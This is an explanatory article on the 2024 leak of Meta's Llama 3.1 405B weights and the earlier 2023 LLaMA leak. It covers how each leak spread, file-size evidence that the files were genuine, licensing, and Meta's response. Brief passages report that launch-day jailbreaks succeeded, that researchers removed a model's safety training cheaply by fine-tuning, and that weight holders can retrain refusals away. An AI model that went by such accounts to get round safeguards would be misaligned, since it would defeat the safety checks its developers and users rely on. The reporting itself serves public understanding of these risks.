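# The leak of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B weights before launch, July 2024

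## Model weights and the 2023 leak of the original LLaMA

On 22 July 2024, about a day before Meta released its language model Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, a copy of the model's weights appeared on Hugging Face, the main website where developers host and share AI models. A torrent of the weights then spread through 4chan, an anonymous message board. In March 2023, someone had also posted Meta's first LLaMA models on 4chan, which Meta had meant to restrict to approved researchers.

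### Weights, files and downloads

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a large body of text, and the developer adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Each number is also called a parameter, and the "405B" in Llama 3.1 405B means that the model has about 405 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

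In early 2023, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept the weights of their newest models private and let customers use them only over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download, usually under a licence with conditions. Some developers use a gated download, which requires the user to give contact details or accept a licence first. A gate controls who can get a copy from the developer, but not what that person does with the file afterwards.

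Training on raw text alone produces a base model, which can only continue a text. In an interview on 6 March 2023, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, explained that a user who wants a base model to describe the theory of relativity types "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and lets the model finish the sentence, rather than asking it a question. Further training on sample questions and answers produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers users and declines some requests. This behaviour is also stored in the weights, so someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

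A torrent is a file that users share directly between their computers, with each downloader passing pieces on to others. It stays available as long as some users keep sharing it, and there is no central server to shut down. New users join through a magnet link, a short text address that fits in a forum post.

A weights file contains little besides the parameters, so its size is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. The number format BF16 uses two bytes per parameter and FP8 uses one. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory, with some loss of quality. The four LLaMA models from 2023 have about 117.4 billion parameters in total. On the page of his download script, shawwn gave the total size of their files as 235,164,838,073 bytes, which is almost exactly two bytes per parameter.

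| Model | Parameters (billions) | Two bytes each | One byte each | Four bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 | 13 GB | 7 GB | 3 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 | 26 GB | 13 GB | 7 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 | 65 GB | 33 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |

The sizes in the table are calculated by multiplication, and the real files are slightly larger. A running model also needs some working memory in addition to the space for its weights. All four of the 2023 models still fit together on an ordinary portable hard disk.

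### From application form to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented four base models, of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, as a way for researchers without large computing budgets to study problems such as bias, toxicity and false statements. Meta published the code for running the models but released the weights only under a non-commercial research licence, granting access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. Meta said it set these limits partly to prevent misuse.

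The models attracted interest well beyond that group because they were small for their ability. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many benchmarks. Approved applicants received a personal download link by email.

The weights appeared on 4chan six days after the announcement. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* traced them to a user called "llamanon", who posted a torrent in a long-running thread about chatbots at around 9:45 pm Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, published on 8 March, and CyberScoop both date the post to Friday 3 March. The earlier date is right, because a user was already offering the torrent to Meta's LLaMA project on the code-sharing site GitHub at 23:05 UTC on 2 March, when it was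 still Thursday in London and throughout the United States. The Indian magazine is the only source for the exact hour of the 4chan post.

The offer on GitHub was a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files. Its title suggested that Meta could save bandwidth by distributing the model through a torrent, and it placed the link beside the form researchers used to apply for access. Analytics India Magazine read this as a dig at the application process. Late on 3 March, another user argued on the same project page that Meta might as well release the weights to everyone, since people with bad intentions could now get them while honest applicants still had to fill in a form. On 4 March, a second pull request linked to a copy on Hugging Face because the torrent was slow.

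The torrent was going to take Presser more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link. It was the personal link Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. Presser used it to download the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, then publicized it. Meta closed the link within two hours.

Presser then copied the files to a Cloudflare storage service, which took him 90 minutes. Large models are normally expensive to give away because storage providers bill for every gigabyte that leaves their servers, but Cloudflare's service charges nothing for outgoing data. He pointed his download script, llama-dl, at the new location and reported that it delivered all four models in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours for the torrent at the time. He assumed that thousands of people used the script.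 He wrote that it might be illegal to use a private link meant for someone else, but argued that individuals should be able to experiment with the tools that professional researchers have.

The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with Meta's official version and told The Verge that they matched. It is less clear who leaked them. Presser doubted that it was a Meta employee and thought that an approved applicant had done it. He thought Meta could identify the person by checking its list of personal links for the one in the torrent. This was an outsider's guess about Meta's system, though a reasonable one. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin.

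### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process and added, "we believe the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that Meta would continue its open research practices.

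Meanwhile, on 6 March, Meta sent takedown requests for the copies on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face complied. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted the notice to one user and warned others against uploading the weights. Vice describes that user's repository as one on GitHub. It was more likely on Hugging Face, because Delangue ran that site and a link to a copy there had been circulating since 4 March.

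On 20 March, OpSec Online sent GitHub a copyright notice on Meta's behalf against Presser's llama-dl (Meta, 2023). The notice also covered the repository's forks, which are copies made by other users, on the ground that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. Llama-dl held a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, and the notice was worded to cover "facilitating the downloading" as well as hosting.

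The notice's legal basis was open to dispute. Users on Meta's project page had been arguing since 3 March that United States copyright law does not protect weights, because a training process produces them rather than a person. The notice asserts Meta's ownership without addressing that question. It removed one convenient way to get the files, 18 days after they first appeared, but could not affect the torrent.

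### What people did with the weights

At first the leak looked less important than it turned out to be, because few people could run the models. The Verge wrote that downloading LLaMA would do very little for the average internet user. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told the site that computing demands would be the "number one constraint", since most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. Early users also complained of rambling, repetitive output. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which did not penalize repetition, and got much better text after changing them.

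The hardware barrier fell within days, mostly through quantization. At two bytes per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter model needs about 130 GB of memory, more than any single graphics processor of the time offered. At one byte it needs 65 GB, and a user reported on 5 March that he was running it on one rented 80 GB processor for $1.50 an hour. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a C++ rewrite of Meta's code that ran the models on ordinary computers. The next day the software developer Simon Willison had the smallest model working on his laptop. Quantized to four bits, it took up 4 GB (Willison, 2023). A day later another programmer got it running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

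Instruction tuning came almost as quickly. On 6 March, Presser had predicted that someone would turn LLaMA into a personal ChatGPT within two years at most. Later that month, a Stanford University group released Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions using examples written by another language model. The group reported that Alpaca performed similarly to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, at modest cost. On 21 March they took the model down, citing hosting costs and safety concerns, but left the code online.

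The leak was responsible for only part of this. Meta had invited university researchers, among others, to apply for access, so a project like Alpaca could have happened without the torrent. Gerganov's program contains no weights. The leak widened the group of people who could use such work from those Meta had approved to anyone who could find a magnet link.

Those who feared misuse expected it soon. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish called the release of such models a terrible idea and wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public and said sophisticated users could conceivably misuse it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there did not seem to be any documented cases. They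 were writing about language models in general, and they did not count student cheating or websites full of AI-written spam as malicious. The weights had been public for only days, and neither side had evidence about LLaMA itself.

Biderman had a different objection. She thought the leak would damage trust between companies and the academics they shared models with, making future releases harder for anyone.

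Three months later, on 6 June 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the potential use of LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk before releasing the model, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the weights. They described the protections around the release as minimal and saw no sign of a meaningful risk assessment. Their complaint therefore covered both the leak and Meta's decision to hand out copies when other companies kept their models on their own servers. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an approach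 based on open science.

Later in 2023, Elizabeth Seger and co-authors forecast in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that leaks of weights would be frequent because the files are small. The LLaMA leak supports their reasoning, since it took only one recipient with an internet connection, and Presser could copy everything in an hour and a half. It is weaker evidence that leaks will be frequent, because Meta had sent the weights to many outsiders, and far fewer people have the chance to leak weights that a company keeps on its own servers.

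### The move to open weights

In March 2023, Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, expected LLaMA to matter mainly as proof that language models could run on consumer hardware, unless Meta relaxed its licence. Meta did so that summer. In June, soon after the senators' letter, VentureBeat reported that the company was working on a version for commercial use, and on 18 July Meta released Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions.

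Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) replaced the research-only terms. It allowed businesses to build products on the weights, but prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million users to get separate permission. According to Meta's instructions, users still had to request a download link, which expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, or request access on Hugging Face and wait a day or two. Applicants no longer had to be researchers. Biderman had feared that the leak would make companies more guarded. This did not happen at Meta, although the company had defended open research from the start and might have loosened its terms anyway.

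Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, again with downloadable weights, and planned to release Llama 3.1 405B the same way on 23 July. The person who leaked the first LLaMA had made public weights that Meta intended to keep within a chosen group, whereas the copy of Llama 3.1 405B that appeared on 22 July 2024 made its weights public about a day before Meta planned to.

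## What leaked on 22 July 2024 and how it spread

Before Meta released Llama 3.1, a table of its test scores, its model card and the weights of the 405B model became public. A model card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its training, test scores and intended use. The material came from different places, although many reports treated it as a single leak. *Llama 3.1 Leaks* (2024), the 22 July issue of AI News, a newsletter that summarizes AI discussion on X, Reddit and Discord, listed the three separately.

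### The test scores and the model card

The scores came from a GitHub repository belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. A Reddit user posted them to r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run language models on their own machines, and the post had 245 comments by the time AI News compiled its issue. Llama 3.1 405B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on ten of the 13 tests listed. It scored 0.968 to GPT-4o's 0.942 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but 0.854 to GPT-4o's 0.921 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

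Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4o on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in the Azure table, or 77%. *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, published by the newsletter GenAI360 on 23 July, said the model beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on "more than 90% of benchmarks". That would have required at least 12 wins against GPT-4o alone in the Azure table. But AI News judged the model to be still behind the leading commercial models. After the launch, *The State of the Art Is Open*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said it outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "by some measures", which fits the Azure scores better than GenAI360's figure does.

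The scores that circulated after the launch were close to the leaked ones, but not all identical. A contributor to Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* page on Hugging Face later proposed adding a GSM8K score of 96.8, the same as in the Azure table. Matuschak recorded a HumanEval score of 89.0 in *LLaMa*, a page of personal notes dated 23 July. That is 3.6 points above the leaked score but still below the 92.1 that Azure had given GPT-4o.

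The difference on HumanEval could come from testing different model variants. An X user claimed that the leaked scores belonged to the base models, whereas companies usually advertise the results of their instruction-tuned models. The test method could also explain the difference, since a model tends to do better when the prompt includes worked examples or lets it reason before answering. The GSM8K score on Meta's page used eight worked examples and written-out reasoning. Without the same details for the Azure tests, the matching GSM8K scores do not show that Microsoft and Meta tested the same variant in the same way.

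The model card covered all three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B). According to AI News, it listed a total training time of 39.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, about 31 million of them for the 405B model. The models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Each model could take in 128,000 tokens at once, up from 8,000 for Llama 3. The 8B model had improved the most, rising from 29 to 52 on MATH, a maths test. The 70B model had risen from 81 to 86 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

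The card was probably genuine. Matuschak's notes from launch day list the same MMLU score for the 70B model as the card does, and Meta announced the same 128,000-token limit.

### From Hugging Face to 4chan and Reddit

A user announced the weights on r/LocalLLaMA in a thread titled "LLaMA 3.1 405B base model available for download". The user gave the size as 764 GiB (about 820 GB), shared a Hugging Face link, a magnet link and a torrent file, and credited a 4chan thread. AI News (2024) summarized the thread in its next issue.

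AI News uses a language model to write its summaries of Reddit, and they contain mistakes. One gives Azure's MMLU score for Llama 3.1 as 94.4%, but Matuschak recorded 88.6 for the 405B model at launch. Another describes reports of the 4chan leak as "likely false", although the same issue covers the thread with the download links. The summaries are good evidence of a thread's existence and what people discussed in it, but weaker evidence of whether a user's claim was true.

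Other reports agree on the basic route. GenAI360 wrote on 23 July that the model had allegedly leaked on Hugging Face the day before and had become available through 4chan. *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, from the Chinese publication NewBeeNLP, dates a user's report of the 4chan leak to the early morning of 23 July. If this means midnight to 6 am in China, it was between 16:00 and 22:00 UTC on 22 July.

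When Wallstreetcn published *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024), the Hugging Face repository was already gone and people were downloading the weights through the magnet link. The article is timestamped 01:25 on 23 July, with no time zone. If that is China time, it corresponds to 17:25 UTC on 22 July. The timeline below uses the later reading, 01:25 UTC on 23 July.

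| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 July | A Hugging Face repository containing the model is visible to the public, according to a Reddit user | AI News |
| By 22 July | An X user reports that Google has indexed a repository for an instruction-tuned 405B model | AI News |
| By 22 July | The Azure scores reach r/LocalLLaMA | AI News |
| 22 July, probably 16:00–22:00 | Users report that the weights are on 4chan | NewBeeNLP |
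| 22 or 23 July | The download links reach r/LocalLLaMA | AI News |
| By 01:25 on 23 July | The Hugging Face repository is offline, but the magnet link works | Wallstreetcn |
| 23 July | Meta releases Llama 3.1 | AI News |

Some reports confused the weights with the Azure scores. The summary above Wallstreetcn's article traces the whole leak to Azure's GitHub repository, but the article itself says only that some people believed the leak because it came from there. NewBeeNLP mentioned a deleted GitHub repository and archived links to a 763.84 GB download in the same sentence. However, AI News mentions Azure's GitHub repository only in connection with the scores, while the r/LocalLLaMA post and GenAI360 trace the weights to Hugging Face and 4chan.

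Parts of the model also circulated separately. The user aldigobbler posted only the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in *llama-3-405b-tokenizer* with the note "who even leaks these models lol?"

### The reaction on r/LocalLLaMA

The download thread attracted 314 comments. Many were about hardware, because almost nobody on the forum owned a machine that could run the model. Users joked about running it on a Nintendo 64 or downloading more graphics memory, and some calculated the cost of renting a server. One planned to quantize the weights to four bits and run the model on seven 24 GB graphics cards. Those cards have 168 GB of memory in total, but the quantized weights would take up about 203 GB, so part of the model would have had to be kept in slower memory.

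Some users wanted the base model because it came without guardrails. Others were more interested in the 8B and 70B models, which they had a better chance of running. A member of a Discord server run by Nous Research, a group that develops open models, raised the legal risk of hosting a leaked model.

Users also doubted whether the files were genuine. Several compared the leak with Miqu, a model that had appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan early in 2024 under an unfamiliar name. Miqu had also looked suspicious, but Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed within days that it was a leaked Mistral model, The Decoder reported. Other users suspected that Meta had leaked Llama 3.1 on purpose for publicity.

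### Who leaked the weights

The leaker is unknown. People at the time suggested an accident on Hugging Face or a deliberate leak by Meta. Given the Miqu case, a company with early access was another possible source.

An accident is the best-supported explanation. The X user AlpinDale wrote that "someone at HF [Hugging Face] forgot to private this repo on time" and that Google had indexed the page. NewBeeNLP also reported that a repository's owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. Users on the Discord server of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many AI models, blamed the leak of the base model on a mistake on Hugging Face. If a repository had been visible since about 20 July, as the Reddit user recalled, people had plenty of time to copy it.

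The repository AlpinDale named was sllhf/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct-FP8. Judging by its name, it held an instruction-tuned model in the one-byte FP8 format, so its files should have totaled roughly 410 GB. The r/LocalLLaMA post offered a base model of 820 GB. If the torrent came from an exposed repository, it was probably a different one.

Members of Hugging Face's Discord server shared links to two other repositories, meta-releases/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and one under an individual user's name titled Llama-3.1-405B. The second title fits the base model, but that repository could have been the source of the leak or a later copy. On r/LocalLLaMA, users noticed that the person who wrote a new download script in Meta's Llama project on GitHub had earlier uploaded a Llama 3.1 model to Hugging Face. Uploading files before a launch is normal preparation, and nothing links that upload to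 the torrent.

A launch partner is a plausible source of the leak because many companies probably had the model early. AI News described a coordinated launch across nearly every company that runs AI models for paying customers, and these companies would have needed time with the weights to prepare. Microsoft had evidently tested the model already. The Miqu leak was a recent precedent, which Mensch attributed to an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Outsiders therefore had an opportunity to leak the weights, but there is no evidence against any particular company.

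The main argument for a deliberate leak is its timing, since a leak a day before the launch brought Meta attention and did it little harm. GenAI360 put the word "accidentally" in quotation marks. Wallstreetcn asked whether Meta had leaked the model intentionally and called doing so an old company tradition, citing the first LLaMA. Meta's takedown requests in 2023 are evidence against that claim. Meta would also have benefited from the attention if the leak had been an accident or had come from a partner, so the benefit doesn't make a deliberate leak more likely than either.

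### Whether the files were genuine

Reports gave the size of the leak as either 763.84 GB or almost 820 GB, and the two figures agree. Many programs count a gigabyte as 2^30 (1,073,741,824) bytes, properly called a GiB, instead of one billion bytes, and 763.84 GiB is 820.17 billion bytes.

The leaked files are about 8.5 GB larger than the model's parameter count would suggest. The software security company Endor Labs lists 405,853,388,800 parameters in BF16 on its page for the official release, *meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B*. At two bytes each, they take up 811.7 GB.

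The model's attention heads account for the gap. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that let a language model draw on earlier words in a text. For each earlier word, a key/value head calculates a key, which helps the model find relevant words, and a value, which carries information from them. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each key/value head needs two grids of 16,384 × 128 parameters, one for keys and one for values. The current version has 8 such heads per layer. A version with 16 would have this many additional parameters:

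126 layers × 8 extra heads × 2 grids × 16,384 × 128 = 4,227,858,432

This brings the total to about 410.08 billion parameters and the size to 820.16 GB, or 763.84 GiB.

Meta's first official upload had 16 key/value heads per layer, not the 8 described in Meta's paper. A reply in *405B or 410B ?* pointed this out after alielfilali01 asked why Hugging Face's label on the new model showed 410 billion parameters. On 1 August, Hugging Face employee ArthurZ began uploading replacement weights for the FP8 version in a proposed change titled *8-kv-heads*, which went live on 9 August. Meta Llama, the company's organization on Hugging Face, made the same change to the other 405B models. In *Num KV heads changed from 16 to 8?*, keremturgutlu complained that several models already trained from the old weights no longer worked with the new ones.

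After JaaackXD worried in *What is the size of the whole repo?* that a 2 TB drive would be too small, a user in the thread reported that the first official version was exactly 820,190,488,692 bytes. The complete repository was 4.9 TB, according to another user, because it contained the model in several formats. The smaller figure is almost exactly what one BF16 copy with 16 heads should take up.

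| Version | Parameters (billions) | Size (GB) | Size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with 8 key/value heads | 405.85 | 811.71 | 755.96 |
| Calculated with 16 key/value heads | 410.08 | 820.16 | 763.84 |
| Leaked files, as reported | not given | 820.17 | 763.84 |
| First official upload, as a user reported it | 410 | 820.19 | 763.86 |

The first official upload is about 28 MB larger than the calculated size of the weights. A tokenizer and a few settings files could account for the difference.

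This match is evidence that the leaked files were genuine, because a fake would likely have been a different size. Someone working from the model's name alone would have aimed for about 810 GB, and someone who knew the standard design with 8 heads would have reached 811.7 GB. The leaked files matched an unusual feature of Meta's first upload, and Wallstreetcn had reported their size before that upload was public.

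The size still does not prove that the files contained Meta's unaltered weights. Someone who had seen the settings file in an exposed repository could have filled files of the right size with random numbers, or someone could have altered the real weights without changing their size. An instruction-tuned model of the same design also takes up the same space as the base model, so the claim that this was the base model depends on the descriptions people gave on Reddit and Discord.

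The leaked weights were probably genuine, judging by their size and the exposed repositories, but this evidence is less direct than it was for the first LLaMA. Di Ferrante settled the question in 2023 by comparing the leaked files with Meta's. The same comparison would settle it here, but reports from before the launch could not include one because Meta had not yet published anything to compare the files with.

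## Meta's response and the effect of a one-day lead

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July, the date AI News had given the day before. Meta is not known to have commented publicly on the leak or to have requested a takedown of the early copies, though an employee's post on X or a private request to a website could have gone unnoticed.

### Interviews during launch week

Several Meta executives spoke to the press that week. VentureBeat mentioned "an alleged leak yesterday" in the first sentence of its launch report, but quoted Ragavan Srinivasan, a Meta vice president, only on the model's performance and uses. Platformer interviewed Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, on launch day, but its article *Meta unleashes its Llama* does not mention the leak.

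Two days after the launch, Joe Spisak, who led the product team behind Llama, was a guest on *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He recalled that Meta had to keep the 405B model to itself for a while after releasing Llama 3 in April, but the leak did not come up. When a host asked for the main argument against releasing the weights, he named competitive concerns, but said they worried Meta less because it was moving so fast.

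The Hugging Face repository had been removed by early on 23 July, the only known step against the leak. Reports do not say whether its owner, Hugging Face or Meta removed it. After the Miqu leak, by contrast, Mistral's chief executive publicly confirmed what had happened, and The Decoder reported that the company seemed to have no plans to take the model down. Meta had sent takedown requests in 2023, but in 2024 a request would have kept the weights off Hugging Face for only a day, until Meta published them there itself.

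### The launch on 23 July

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and called the largest the first openly available model to rival the best commercial ones. Meta offered the weights as a gated download. More than 25 partners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, offered services for the models from the first day, so people could use the 405B model over the internet without downloading it. Meta also published an FP8 version.

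The new licence let developers use Llama's answers to train other models, which earlier versions had prohibited. Spisak said this took many meetings with Zuckerberg. Willison welcomed the change but noted that researchers had mostly ignored the old restriction.

Meta also released two safety tools, which it described in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). Llama Guard 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta trained to detect harmful content in users' requests and a model's answers. Prompt Guard checks for jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material from an untrusted source. Both tools run alongside the main model, and developers decide whether to use them.

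Zuckerberg explained the release in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quoted much of it in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He expected competition to stay so intense that Meta would not lose a large advantage by giving away any one model. He also said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data center designs, which suppliers then adopted as a standard. Siegler found this last argument more convincing, but noted that Zuckerberg never explained how Meta would make money from AI.

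### Whether the licence covered an early copy

The licence on Hugging Face gives 23 July 2024 as the release date and defines "Llama 3.1" as the models, weights and code "distributed by Meta" on the company's download page. This definition probably identifies the model that the licence covers, regardless of where someone got a copy, because a literal reading would exclude the copies that Meta distributes on Hugging Face as well as a torrent from 4chan.

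If so, a person who downloaded the torrent on 22 July had no licence that day, because Meta had not yet offered one, but could get one the next day by accepting the terms. The agreement begins when a user accepts it or gains "access to the Llama Materials", so it might even have applied automatically from 23 July. One argument against this is that the licence limits those materials to what Meta has "made available under this Agreement", and Meta did not make the torrent available. Nothing in the text permits copying done before the agreement began. This is only a reading of the licence, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

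The person who uploaded the weights had a weaker legal position than those who downloaded them. The licence lets users pass the model on if they include a copy of the agreement and a notice of Meta's copyright. On 22 July the uploader had no public licence to rely on, and an uploader who worked for Meta or a launch partner may also have broken a promise of confidentiality. Meta's legal claim would still have depended partly on whether copyright protects weights, which people had already disputed in 2023.

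The licence also contains an acceptable use policy that prohibits uses including spam, malware and work on weapons. Someone with an early copy had arguably not agreed to it. Laws against fraud and hacking still applied to them, and a person willing to break those laws was unlikely to follow Meta's policy.

### Download time

If Meta launched the model at 9 am in California (16:00 UTC), the torrent was available 18 to 24 hours earlier, judging by the first reports of it on 4chan. Downloading the 820 GB used up much of that time, since it takes just over 16 hours at 14 megabytes a second (about 112 megabits a second).

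| Download speed | BF16 copy (820 GB) | FP8 copy (410 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9 MB/s, the average for a six-hour download of the 2023 torrent | 20.9 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 14 MB/s | 16.3 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 125 MB/s, a full gigabit connection | 1.8 hours | 55 minutes |
| 220 MB/s, Presser's speed from Meta's servers in 2023 | 1 hour | 31 minutes |

A torrent's speed depends on the downloader's connection, how many people have the files, and how quickly they can send them. At 14 megabytes a second, someone who started as soon as the link appeared would have finished about two to eight hours before the launch. After the launch, anyone could use the model through one of Meta's partners without waiting for a download.

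If the Reddit user remembered the date correctly, anyone who copied an exposed Hugging Face repository could have had the files up to three days early. The download would probably also have been faster than the torrent.

### Hardware and early use

Running the model was harder than downloading it. A standard AI server with eight Nvidia H100 processors has 640 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB per processor. The 820 GB BF16 model does not fit, so an early user needed two such servers working together or a different kind of machine. AMD advertised in *Revolutionizing AI* that a server with eight of its MI300X processors could hold the whole model at 16 bits per parameter.

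The other option was to quantize the weights. An FP8 copy fits on one H100 server, with about 230 GB left for working memory. Meta released an FP8 copy at launch and had worked with the developers of vLLM and other programs for running models to have their software ready that day. People with the torrent had to make their own FP8 copy and get the model working without the updated software. Members of OpenRouter's Discord server were still waiting for software that could run the model efficiently.

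Users on the Nous Research server calculated that even at two bits per parameter, the model would need about 102 GB, more than four 24 GB graphics cards can hold. After the launch, a user named Alyssa Vance mocked Meta's claim that running the model yourself would cost half as much as paying for GPT-4o. She wrote that this was true for someone with millions of dollars in hardware, full-time engineers and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock.

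The instruction-tuned FP8 repository that AlpinDale named would have been more practical, because someone who copied it could have run it on a single server and asked it questions directly. There is no report of anyone doing this.

One remark may be a sign that somebody used the model early. AI News listed AlpinDale as noting, before the launch, that the 405B model "can't draw unicorns". Asking a language model to write code that draws a unicorn was a popular informal test at the time. AI News does not say who might have tried the model or which copy they used, and AlpinDale could have heard about the result from a person with authorized access.

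The lead was also short compared with the work people wanted to do. Srinivasan described the 405B model as a teacher whose answers developers could use to train smaller models, and Spisak called it a "massive teacher for other models". Generating enough answers and training a model on them is a large project, so a team with an early copy could have started sooner but probably not finished before the launch.

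### A model without safeguards

The leaked model was reportedly the base model, so a user who wanted a fraudulent email could write the opening lines and let the model continue. Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard would interfere only if the user installed them.

The same was true of the official release, because Meta published the base model too. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger thezvi argued that anyone who wanted to get around Meta's safety measures would succeed. A user known as Pliny the Prompter got past the safeguards on launch day and called it "a piece of cake". Jeffrey Ladish said that his group, Palisade Research, had removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50. He expected that doing the same to the 405B model would cost more, but not much more.

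Meta had tested how much the model could add to an attacker's abilities. For chemical and biological weapons, it compared the model's help with what people could find on the internet, focusing on attackers with low or moderate skill. It also tested the model's use in hacking and spear-phishing (sending deceptive messages written for a particular target). In both areas, Meta reported no meaningful increase in what attackers could do.

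thezvi thought that the model was almost certainly safe enough to release, but based this on experience with other models of similar ability. In his view, Meta's tests meant little unless the testers had used a version without safeguards, since that was what the public would get. He also questioned the phishing results. Another language model had judged the 405B model successful in 14% of attempts and the smaller 70B model in 24%, and he suspected that the 70B model had been the judge. If the tests did miss a danger, the leak exposed people to it about a day earlier than the launch would have.

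### How much the leak mattered

The leak probably added almost no risk of misuse. Meta had already decided to publish the weights, its partners were ready to offer the model, and most people who downloaded the torrent had little or no time to use it before the launch. The model was also expensive to run, which made it a poor choice for ordinary scams. thezvi expected spammers to stick with cheaper models because a small gain in quality would not be worth the cost.

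The leak revealed a weakness in how Meta and its partners protected the model. In his letter, Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed would not stop China from getting them, because "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He added that most technology companies were far from operating in a way that would make theft harder. He was writing about espionage and did not mention the leak, but a copy of Meta's largest model, which at 820 GB would fit on a one-terabyte drive, had leaked the day before.

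The leak is limited evidence for his claim. If the weights came from an exposed Hugging Face repository, nobody had to break into Meta's systems, and Meta had uploaded or shared the files because it was about to publish them. A company can guard a model more closely when it intends to keep it private. But the same kind of mistake would be much more serious if a developer were still deciding whether a model was safe to release.

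The leak also took away Meta's last chance to delay. If a tester had discovered a serious danger on the evening of 22 July, Meta could have cancelled the launch, but it could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded. Ladish made the same point about the official release, which he called a decision that "can never be undone". Platformer noted that Meta's rivals could shut down a dangerous system running on their own servers, whereas Meta lost control of Llama 3.1 once it went online. There is no sign that Meta was considering a delay, so losing this option probably made no difference in July 2024.

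Losing a day before launch could matter more with a later model. thezvi supported releasing Llama 3.1, but worried that Meta would keep publishing more capable models until one was dangerous, and that Meta's tests might not detect the danger. If such a model leaked a day before its planned launch, someone could discover the danger during that day, when the weights were already out.

### Later models and release policy

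Llama 3.1 405B ranked second of 67 models at its release on an index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, which combines scores from many tests. By June 2026 it was tied for 169th of 248. Its score was 128, the same as GPT-4o's, while the best model had 173.

Meta also became more cautious about publishing weights. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had said Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Meta later introduced a new family of models called Muse. In August 2026, its developer site listed them alongside Llama 3 and Llama 4.

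On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. An Associated Press report carried by WDBO called its licence "permissive". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta was resuming open releases and planned to publish the weights of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. There is no evidence that the 2024 leak influenced either the more cautious policy or the return to open releases.

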